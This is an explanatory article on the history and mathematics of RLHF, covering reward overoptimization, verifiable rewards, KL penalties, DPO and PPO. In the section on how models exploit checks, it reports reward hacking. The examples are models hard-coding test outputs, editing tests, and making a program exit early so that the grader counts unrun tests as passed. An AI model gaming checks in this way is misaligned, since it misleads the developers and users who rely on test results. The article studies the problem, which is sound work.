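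Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because they skipped opening pleasantries such as "hello". Labelers slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences.

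Copying made the summaries more accurate. In a small check by the researchers, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the original GPT-2 in both cases. But accuracy does not explain why labelers rejected the human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the main message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to labelers using copying as a quick test of accuracy. They wanted to work fast, the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and they could quickly see that a sentence came from the source. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

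So the reinforcement learning worked, and the reward model may have predicted the labelers' ratings well, but the labels were the weak point. A programming error showed that the method optimizes whatever reward it is given. The error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text but was trained toward the lowest possible score. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

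Much had changed between the two experiments:

| | Robots and Atari games, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Two clips, usually from different situations | Four texts for the same prompt |
| What the reward model scored | Each step, added up over the clip | The complete text, once |
| Reward model | Several networks trained from scratch | One network, built from the pretrained language model |
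| Policy at the start | Random weights | Pretrained language model |
| Comparisons | 700 for a robot, 5,500 for a game | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Protection against exploiting the reward model | New comparisons during training | A KL penalty and, for summaries, new comparisons |
| Independent measure of success | The task's own score | None beyond people's opinions and rough measures such as ROUGE |

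Pretraining made the problem easier because neither the policy nor the reward model had to learn English from the comparisons. The difference in the last row made it harder. If the labelers had misjudged the running robot, researchers could have found the mistake by measuring its speed, but there is no equivalent measurement for a summary.

### Better labels and broader tasks

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues concentrated on the quality of the labels. They trained their labelers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of model training, which made quality easier to check. The labelers then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on these comparisons, wrote Reddit summaries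 that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large with only supervised training. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from a single task to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairwise comparisons for training the reward model. The result was InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers preferred answers from its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

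Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model fits the preferences of a particular group, mainly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values in general.

### Does a preference have a right answer?

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue that RLHF took its algorithms from control without the conditions that made them suitable there. A control problem normally has a clear measure of success, such as using as little energy as possible, so it makes sense to speak of an optimal policy. The reward function is also fixed, so the robot gets the same reward whenever it takes the same action in the same state.

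People's preferences change over time, even during a long labeling session, and depend on how the options appear on the screen. A reward model also has to combine many people's preferences into one score for each answer. Suppose three labelers rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best fit of the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. The policy then gets the same reward for any of them, although every labeler has a clear preference.

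Averaging also hides disagreement that has a reason behind it, such as when an expert and a beginner want different explanations. According to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, reward models agreed with people in only about 60% to 75% of comparisons. Developers often treat the remaining disagreement as noise, but some of it may reflect real differences between people.

Preferences are useful when nobody can write a reward function, which happens in control as well as in language. Akrour and colleagues turned to rankings because they could not write a reward for a robot swarm, and Christiano and colleagues did so because nobody could write one for scrambling eggs. Rewards in control look easy to specify partly because researchers choose benchmarks with a convenient score. It is more useful to distinguish tasks whose success a program can measure from tasks where someone has to judge it, since both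 kinds exist in robotics and in language.

### Optimizing a reward model too far

Even if all labelers agreed, a reward model would still make mistakes, and training against it pushes a policy toward high scores, including mistaken ones. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising and eventually became anti-correlated with people's preferences. The researchers note that similar behavior had already appeared with learned rewards in robotics.

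Measuring the effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model, with 6 billion weights, labeled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels and optimized policies against those models. They could then measure any policy's gold score at any time.

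They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the original one. The gold score, measured as the gain over the original policy, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

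The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the initial gain and $\beta$ represents how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-$n$, this is $d = \alpha/2\beta$, half the distance at which the gain disappears. For reinforcement learning, it is $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, about 37% of the corresponding distance. Since the KL divergence is the square of $d$, these points are at 25% and about 14% of the divergence at which the gain disappears.

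Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably more, which is mildly reassuring, though the researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion weights.

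The decline requires systematic errors, where some kind of bad answer reliably gets a high score. A policy can then learn to exploit the error on every prompt. Random error alone would make the gains smaller but wouldn't reverse them. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average in true quality, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. A bias toward longer answers is a plausible example of a systematic error. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model with 6.7 billion weights scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

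The gold model is a simplification, because it scores consistently and shares its basic design with the models it trains. Human preferences are messier, so Gao and colleagues' constants should not carry over directly, but Stiennon and colleagues' results with real people show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Correcting for length did not prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

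In practice, developers need to know how far a policy can safely move given the comparisons available. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the permitted KL divergence as a budget that should depend on the number of comparisons.

### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for the main part of R1's training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and used GRPO to train the model on problems in mathematics, programming and science. A program compared each final answer with the known solution or ran the model's code. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning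 between the required markers.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it examples of how to reason. During training, the model began to check its own work and to try other approaches when one failed, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, starting with examples of readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8%, so R1-Zero already had almost all of R1's mathematical ability.

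A reward based on checking answers resembles the score of a game more than it resembles the reward in RLHF. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can play millions of games without human judgment. A program can likewise check many answers. The check stays valid however much the policy changes, because a solution can be correct even if it looks like nothing in the training data. A reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers, which long training produces. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because a policy would exploit them in large-scale training.

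These rewards are simpler in one respect than those for most robots, because scoring an exam answer doesn't require weighing one goal against another. The walker's designer had to decide how many points a meter per second was worth compared with staying upright, and a different choice could produce a different gait. But R1-Zero got only one score per answer, and it could learn from so little feedback because it already solved 15.6% of the problems when training began.

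R1 still used preferences in its last stage, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but other developers copied the early stages. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun says that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### How models exploit the checks

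A verifiable reward measures only what the program checks. In mathematics that is usually the final answer, so a flawed argument that ends in the right number receives the full reward. This matters more when the answer is easy to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, compared with one in two on a true-or-false question. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training still favors sound reasoning, because sound arguments reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. That is true on average, but not necessarily for a particular problem.

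Software offers more ways to earn reward without doing the task. If the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a program can pass them all by storing the three sorted lists and returning the matching one, even though it cannot sort anything else. A model that can edit files may also change the tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to make its program exit early, so that the remaining tests never ran and the grading software counted the task as solved.

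Game-playing programs had done much the same. Kaufmann and colleagues mention one that quit the game early to avoid losing points, and others that exploited faults in a simulator. Developers still face the problem in 2026, and it becomes harder as models take on longer tasks with access to more files and tools. A faulty test is easier to repair than a biased reward model, because an engineer can read the code and fix it. But someone has to notice the fault first, and the training score rises whether the model learns to solve the task or to get around the test.

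## Keeping the trained model close to the original

The most common protection against a policy that exploits a flawed reward is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the reference model. Control theorists worked out the mathematics of this penalty about ten years before anyone used it on a network that generates sequences. They wanted to make control problems easier to solve and were not concerned with flawed rewards.

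### Passive dynamics

A physical system moves even when nobody controls it, and control theorists call this behavior its passive dynamics. A pendulum swings, and a walking robot with its motors off falls over. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, proposed penalizing a controller by how much it changes these dynamics. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. At each step, the penalty is the KL divergence of these probabilities from the passive ones, plus a term that depends on the state. A transition that never happens passively would carry an infinite penalty, so the controller cannot jump straight to its goal.

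*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the controller can bias the coin. A fair coin costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time avoids that cost but adds a KL cost of 0.69. The best choice is a 27% chance of heads, which brings the total to 0.38.

With this kind of cost, a formula gives the best action, so the controller does not have to search for it. The equation that links the values of neighboring states also becomes linear. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $s$, $q(s)$ the state's own cost and $p$ the passive dynamics. Then, with $z(s) = e^{-v(s)}$,

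$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s')$$

Linear equations are much easier to solve than the usual nonlinear ones. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found the lengths of the shortest paths to a destination about five times as fast as dynamic programming, the standard approach.

Kappen had published a related result in 2005, known as path integral control, for machines that move continuously. It computes how to steer from many runs in which only random noise drives the machine, weighting each run by $e^{-\text{cost}}$. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that this is a special case of KL control and mentioned that other researchers had used it on a walking robot dog. In the continuous case, the KL cost is proportional to the square of the control signal, so for a robot it is an ordinary effort cost,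 with the same form as the simulated walker's penalty on squared torques.

### The optimal policy

In language model training, the reference model takes the place of the passive dynamics. Todorov assumed that the controller directly sets the probabilities of the next states. This assumption fits a robot poorly, since its motors can only apply forces, but it holds exactly for a language model, because choosing a token is the same as choosing the next state.

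For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the objective is the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Writing out the divergence gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right)\right]$$

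The product in the inner brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is highest when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

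Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers to a prompt, with the following probabilities and rewards.

| | Reference model | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Answer C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| KL divergence | 0 | | 0.34 | 1.21 |

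Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. A model that always gave answer C would earn a reward of 2 with a divergence of 2.30, so with $\beta = 1$ it would score −0.30 on the objective, worse than the untrained model's 0.40. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the answer's reward.

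$Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute for a language model because it is a sum over every possible answer. The training program therefore subtracts $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled answer and updates the model with an ordinary policy gradient algorithm.

### Weighted imitation in robot learning

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robot arms to learn to follow a path without a model of the arm's mechanics. They considered policy gradients too slow, and random search could suddenly change the policy in ways unsafe for a real machine. In their method, the robot tries slightly random actions, and a program fits the policy to them by regression. This is behavior cloning of the robot's own actions, except that each action is weighted by an exponential function of its reward, so actions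 with higher rewards influence the policy more.

The three answers show how this relates to the KL penalty. If the reference model writes 1,000 answers, about 700 will be A, 200 B and 100 C. Weighting each answer by $e^r$ gives totals of 700, 544 and 739, or 35%, 27% and 37% of the whole. These are the optimal probabilities for $\beta = 1$, and weighted imitation finds them without computing $Z$ separately.

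In simulation, an arm with three joints learned motor commands almost identical to the best possible ones after about two hours of practice. An arm with seven joints needed six hours and followed the path almost as accurately, but its commands were less efficient.

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, set a limit on the KL divergence and had the algorithm compute the corresponding $\beta$. They were concerned that a policy which copies whatever worked best in a small sample discards most of the data and relies on lucky results. The new policy is again the old one multiplied by an exponential, this time of how much better than expected each action turned out. They tested the method on a simulated robot that chose among stored table tennis strokes. A policy that began with a success rate of about 24% stopped improving at about 39%, while a better starting policy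 reached up to 59%.

When relative entropy policy search runs in repeated rounds, it measures divergence from the latest policy, so the reference moves with every update. In the example, two updates with $\beta = 1$, the second starting from the result of the first, give exactly the probabilities in the table's last column. Ten updates would raise the probability of answer C above 99.9%. The trust region in TRPO and PPO also limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting policy. The KL penalty in RLHF normally measures divergence from one fixed model, so it can keep the policy close to that model throughout a long training run.

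### From melodies to language models

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. The researchers first trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated were dull, and 63% of the notes belonged to excessively long repetitions. The researchers then wrote a reward based on a composition textbook. It favored staying in key and repeating short motifs, and subtracted 100 points for each excessively repeated note.

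They did not expect these rules to capture everything that makes a melody pleasant, so they kept a frozen copy of the network and penalized divergence from it. Three versions of the method, all related to Q-learning, nearly eliminated the repeated notes. In the best two, the share of notes in motifs rose from 6% to about 75%. Listeners preferred the melodies from all three to those of the original network. Another network was trained on the rules alone, without the penalty. The original network gave that network's notes a typical probability of only 2.6%, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. By this measure, the network trained on rules alone had lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs.

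A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, revealed a weakness of the KL penalty. The network learned to score well by writing a single "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add further penalties to stop it. Even then it favored simple molecules, and a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because carbon was already very common in the original network's output. Similarly, the penalty would not stop a language model from exploiting a reward for flattery if the original model already flattered its users.

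Jaques applied the method to dialogue in 2019, and OpenAI used the same penalty in its GPT-2 experiments that year. In control, the penalty had represented the effort of departing from a system's passive dynamics, which contain no knowledge of how to do a task well. In language models, it reduced the risk of losing what the policy had learned in pretraining, the source of nearly all its knowledge.

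### A Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the KL penalty changes the kind of problem that training solves. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer or answers with the highest reward. This would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, and it is undesirable for a model that should produce varied text.

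With the penalty, the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and $\pi^*$ is the revised belief. In the table, answer C has a prior of 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the evidence for C is 7.4 times as strong as the evidence for A, which raises C's probability to 37%. Training then amounts to finding the network closest to this revised belief.

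This reading helps separate two kinds of failure. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training may not reach the target. The reading also covers methods that do not train the model, such as discarding unacceptable answers and sampling again. Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty ruins a model, and that other methods of approaching a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

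The mathematics is sound, but the Bayesian interpretation gives little practical guidance. The developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing $\beta$, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers limited help with such choices. The interpretation also describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but developers usually stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a relevant result from Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments. Policies trained with a KL penalty got higher scores from the reward model they were trained on than policies trained without one at the same KL distance from the original, but their gold scores were no higher. In those experiments, stopping early worked as well as the penalty.

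### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimal policy can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which can be recovered by comparing the policy with the reference model. In the table's column for $\beta = 1$, the logarithms of the probability ratios are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z$, which is 0.68.

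Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, saw that the unknown $Z(x)$ does not matter for learning from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, $y_w$ for the answer that people preferred, $y_l$ for the one they rejected, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. Substituting the formula into the usual loss for a reward model then gives a loss for the policy itself:

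$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer. A simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
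|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen reference model | Yes | Yes |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No, the policy implies one |
| New answers during training | Yes | No |
| Critic | Yes | No |

The method comes partly from work on robot learning. Rafailov and colleagues cite Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression among the sources of the formula for the optimal policy, and in their list of contributions they credit Archit Sharma with starting the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO.

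The researchers tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which they had started DPO training, with any setting they tried, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO. It was therefore clearer that DPO was simpler than PPO than that it outperformed a well-tuned version of it.

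### Is DPO reinforcement learning?

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss token by token and concludes that DPO is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In this account, the scores from which a language model computes its token probabilities are a Q-function, and DPO adjusts this Q-function until its implied rewards agree with the comparisons. If the account is right, the ratio $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single token should show how much that token contributed to the reward. The researchers found that DPO does assign some credit to individual tokens, and that searching for answers with a high total probability improved the results.

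The same derivation implies that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward, even a model not trained on preference comparisons. Calling DPO a form of Q-learning therefore does little to distinguish it from supervised training. DPO has the same objective as RLHF but involves no trial and error, because it uses supervised learning on a fixed dataset instead of generating new answers and scoring them.

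### What DPO loses without new answers

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists two advantages of DPO: its updates are less noisy than those of PPO or GRPO, and it can learn from answers that another model wrote. However, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Suppose a model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.2 each, and training lowers these to 0.1 and 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer rises from 50% to 91%, so the loss falls sharply. But the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.6 to 0.89, and nobody has judged them. A policy gradient method would sample and score some of these answers, which would show whether they were bad.

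*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online methods, which train on new answers, with offline methods, which train on a fixed set. At their best, the online methods performed better across a range of KL divergences from the starting model. The models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but they wrote worse answers. Recognizing a good answer and producing one are evidently different skills, and training on fixed pairs of answers mainly improves the first.

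New comparisons of a model's own answers also improve it more than the same number of existing comparisons. *LIONs* (2024) trained a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion weights and measured it on Arena-Hard, an automated test of chat answers. The model's score rose from 8.8 to 12.7 after DPO on 10,000 existing comparisons, and to 14.9 after DPO on 100,000. Adding 10,000 comparisons of the model's own answers to the first 10,000 gave about the same result as the 100,000 with one-fifth of the data.

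That last procedure, called iterative DPO, alternates between generating answers, judging them and training, which restores the step that DPO had removed. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a study by Xu and colleagues in which iterative training worked better than training on static data, because DPO is sensitive to differences between the model's answers and those in the dataset. Even so, DPO failed to improve results on difficult programming tasks.

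The gap between training on fixed data and iterative training had narrowed by 2026, but Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, still found iterative DPO generally stronger than the fixed-data version. Zhang's alternative first trains a separate model to predict preferences, then trains the policy on that model's predicted probabilities. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time. It needed no new answers but did need an explicit model of preferences, which DPO had been designed to avoid.

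### Training without the penalty

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty in RLHF. It keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied. The first reason largely stops applying when a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, so some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, leaves it out because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run a second copy of the model.

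Policies trained on their own answers may stay fairly close to the original even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. One experiment trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Another trained OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a pretrained model of images and text, to pick up a can in a simulator, and used opening and closing drawers as the unrelated test. The models learned the new tasks with both methods. Their scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly the same with GRPO but fell considerably with supervised training.

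The explanation starts from the fact that many policies can solve the same task. Suppose answers B and C in the table are correct and A is wrong. If the reference model generates answers and a program keeps only the correct ones, B and C remain in their original ratio of two to one. A policy with these proportions has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the reference model, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. Supervised training on examples that all happen to be C would produce an equally accurate policy with a divergence of 2.30.

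Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea with a small network that had to label each image of a digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so the source of the training data mattered more than the algorithm.

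It is less certain how well the divergence predicts forgetting. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised training. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models and tasks was only 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. Part of the difference may be noise, since the paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples.

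These results weaken Korbak and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning without a penalty ruins a model, at least for small models and a reward that is hard to exploit. They do not show that the penalty is unnecessary when a policy trains against a reward model, because overoptimization can move the policy ever farther from the original. The melody network that trained without a frozen copy shows how far a model can drift, although it learned by Q-learning from stored experience as well as its current output.

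## Policy gradient methods from robots to reasoning models

The KL penalty sets the goal of training, and a separate algorithm updates the policy to move toward it. Developers usually trained the first RLHF language models with PPO, which OpenAI had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. According to Lambert, many early projects built on PPO because people knew that ChatGPT used a variant of it. Developers have since removed large parts of the algorithm, mainly because those parts solve problems that are much less severe for a pretrained language model than for a walking robot.

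### How far to move in one update

A policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights but not how far to change them. If the step is too large, a robot that could walk may start to fall over, and the next batch of training data then consists of falls. Supervised training recovers from a bad step more easily because its data stay the same.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, measured a step by how much it changes the policy's behavior. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximizes

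$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, \hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_t\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

The data come from the old policy, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of each recorded action. The ratio reweights each action by how much more or less likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. The resulting estimate is reliable only near the old policy, because a policy that acts differently soon reaches states that the data do not cover.

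"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) proves that the true return is at least this estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state. An algorithm that maximizes this lower bound can never make the policy worse, provided it knows the exact advantages. The constant is $4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 40,000 times the largest advantage, so the penalty would make the steps too small to be useful. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and instead caps the average divergence at a fixed value, which was 0.01 in the robot experiments. If a policy chooses between two equally likely actions, this cap lets the probability of one rise from 50% to about 57% in a single update.

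TRPO was compared mainly with the natural policy gradient, an older method that updates the policy in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit. Even with its best step size, the older method never learned to move a simulated hopper or walker forward, while TRPO learned both gaits. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) later used TRPO to train policies for legged robots.

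### Judging an action before the run ends

TRPO still needs good estimates of the advantage. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues tested on running robots the same year, combines observed rewards with a critic's predictions $V$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The term $\delta_t$ measures how much better one step went than the critic had predicted. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count.

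Suppose the critic predicts 250 more points for the walker. A push earns 3 points, but the prediction then falls to 235, so $\delta$ is −12. On the next step the robot catches itself and earns another 3 points, and the prediction rises to 240, so $\delta$ is +8. After that, everything goes as predicted, so $\delta$ is 0. Without discounting, the push has an advantage of −12 with $\lambda = 0$, −4 with $\lambda = 1$ and −4.4 with $\lambda = 0.95$.

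With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's predictions all cancel except the first, which serves as a baseline. A poor critic then causes no bias, but the estimate contains the noise of the whole run. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate has little noise but depends entirely on the critic. For the two-legged robot, the best values of $\lambda$ were 0.96 to 0.99. With $\lambda = 0.97$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights fade over about 25 steps, or a quarter of a second in that simulator, and the estimate relies on the critic for everything later. The critic, a network of the same small size as the policy, always helped a robot learn to stand up from the ground.

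### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO was reliable but complicated, because each update has to solve a constrained optimization problem. It also did not work with networks that contain random noise or that share weights between policy and critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the same reliability from ordinary gradient steps. They also wanted to pass over each batch of data several times, which tends to produce destructively large updates with a plain policy gradient. Write $w_t$ for the probability ratio in TRPO's objective. PPO maximizes

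$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The first term inside the minimum is TRPO's objective. In the second term, the clip function pulls any ratio outside the range back to its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The minimum then keeps the smaller of the two terms, as four cases show:

| Advantage | Ratio | First term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the action |
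|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | More likely |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Less likely |

When the minimum is the clipped term, small changes to the weights do not affect it, so the gradient is zero. This happens when a good action has already become much more likely or a bad one much less likely. When a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still correct the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to leave the range, but updates for other actions can still push a ratio past 1.2.

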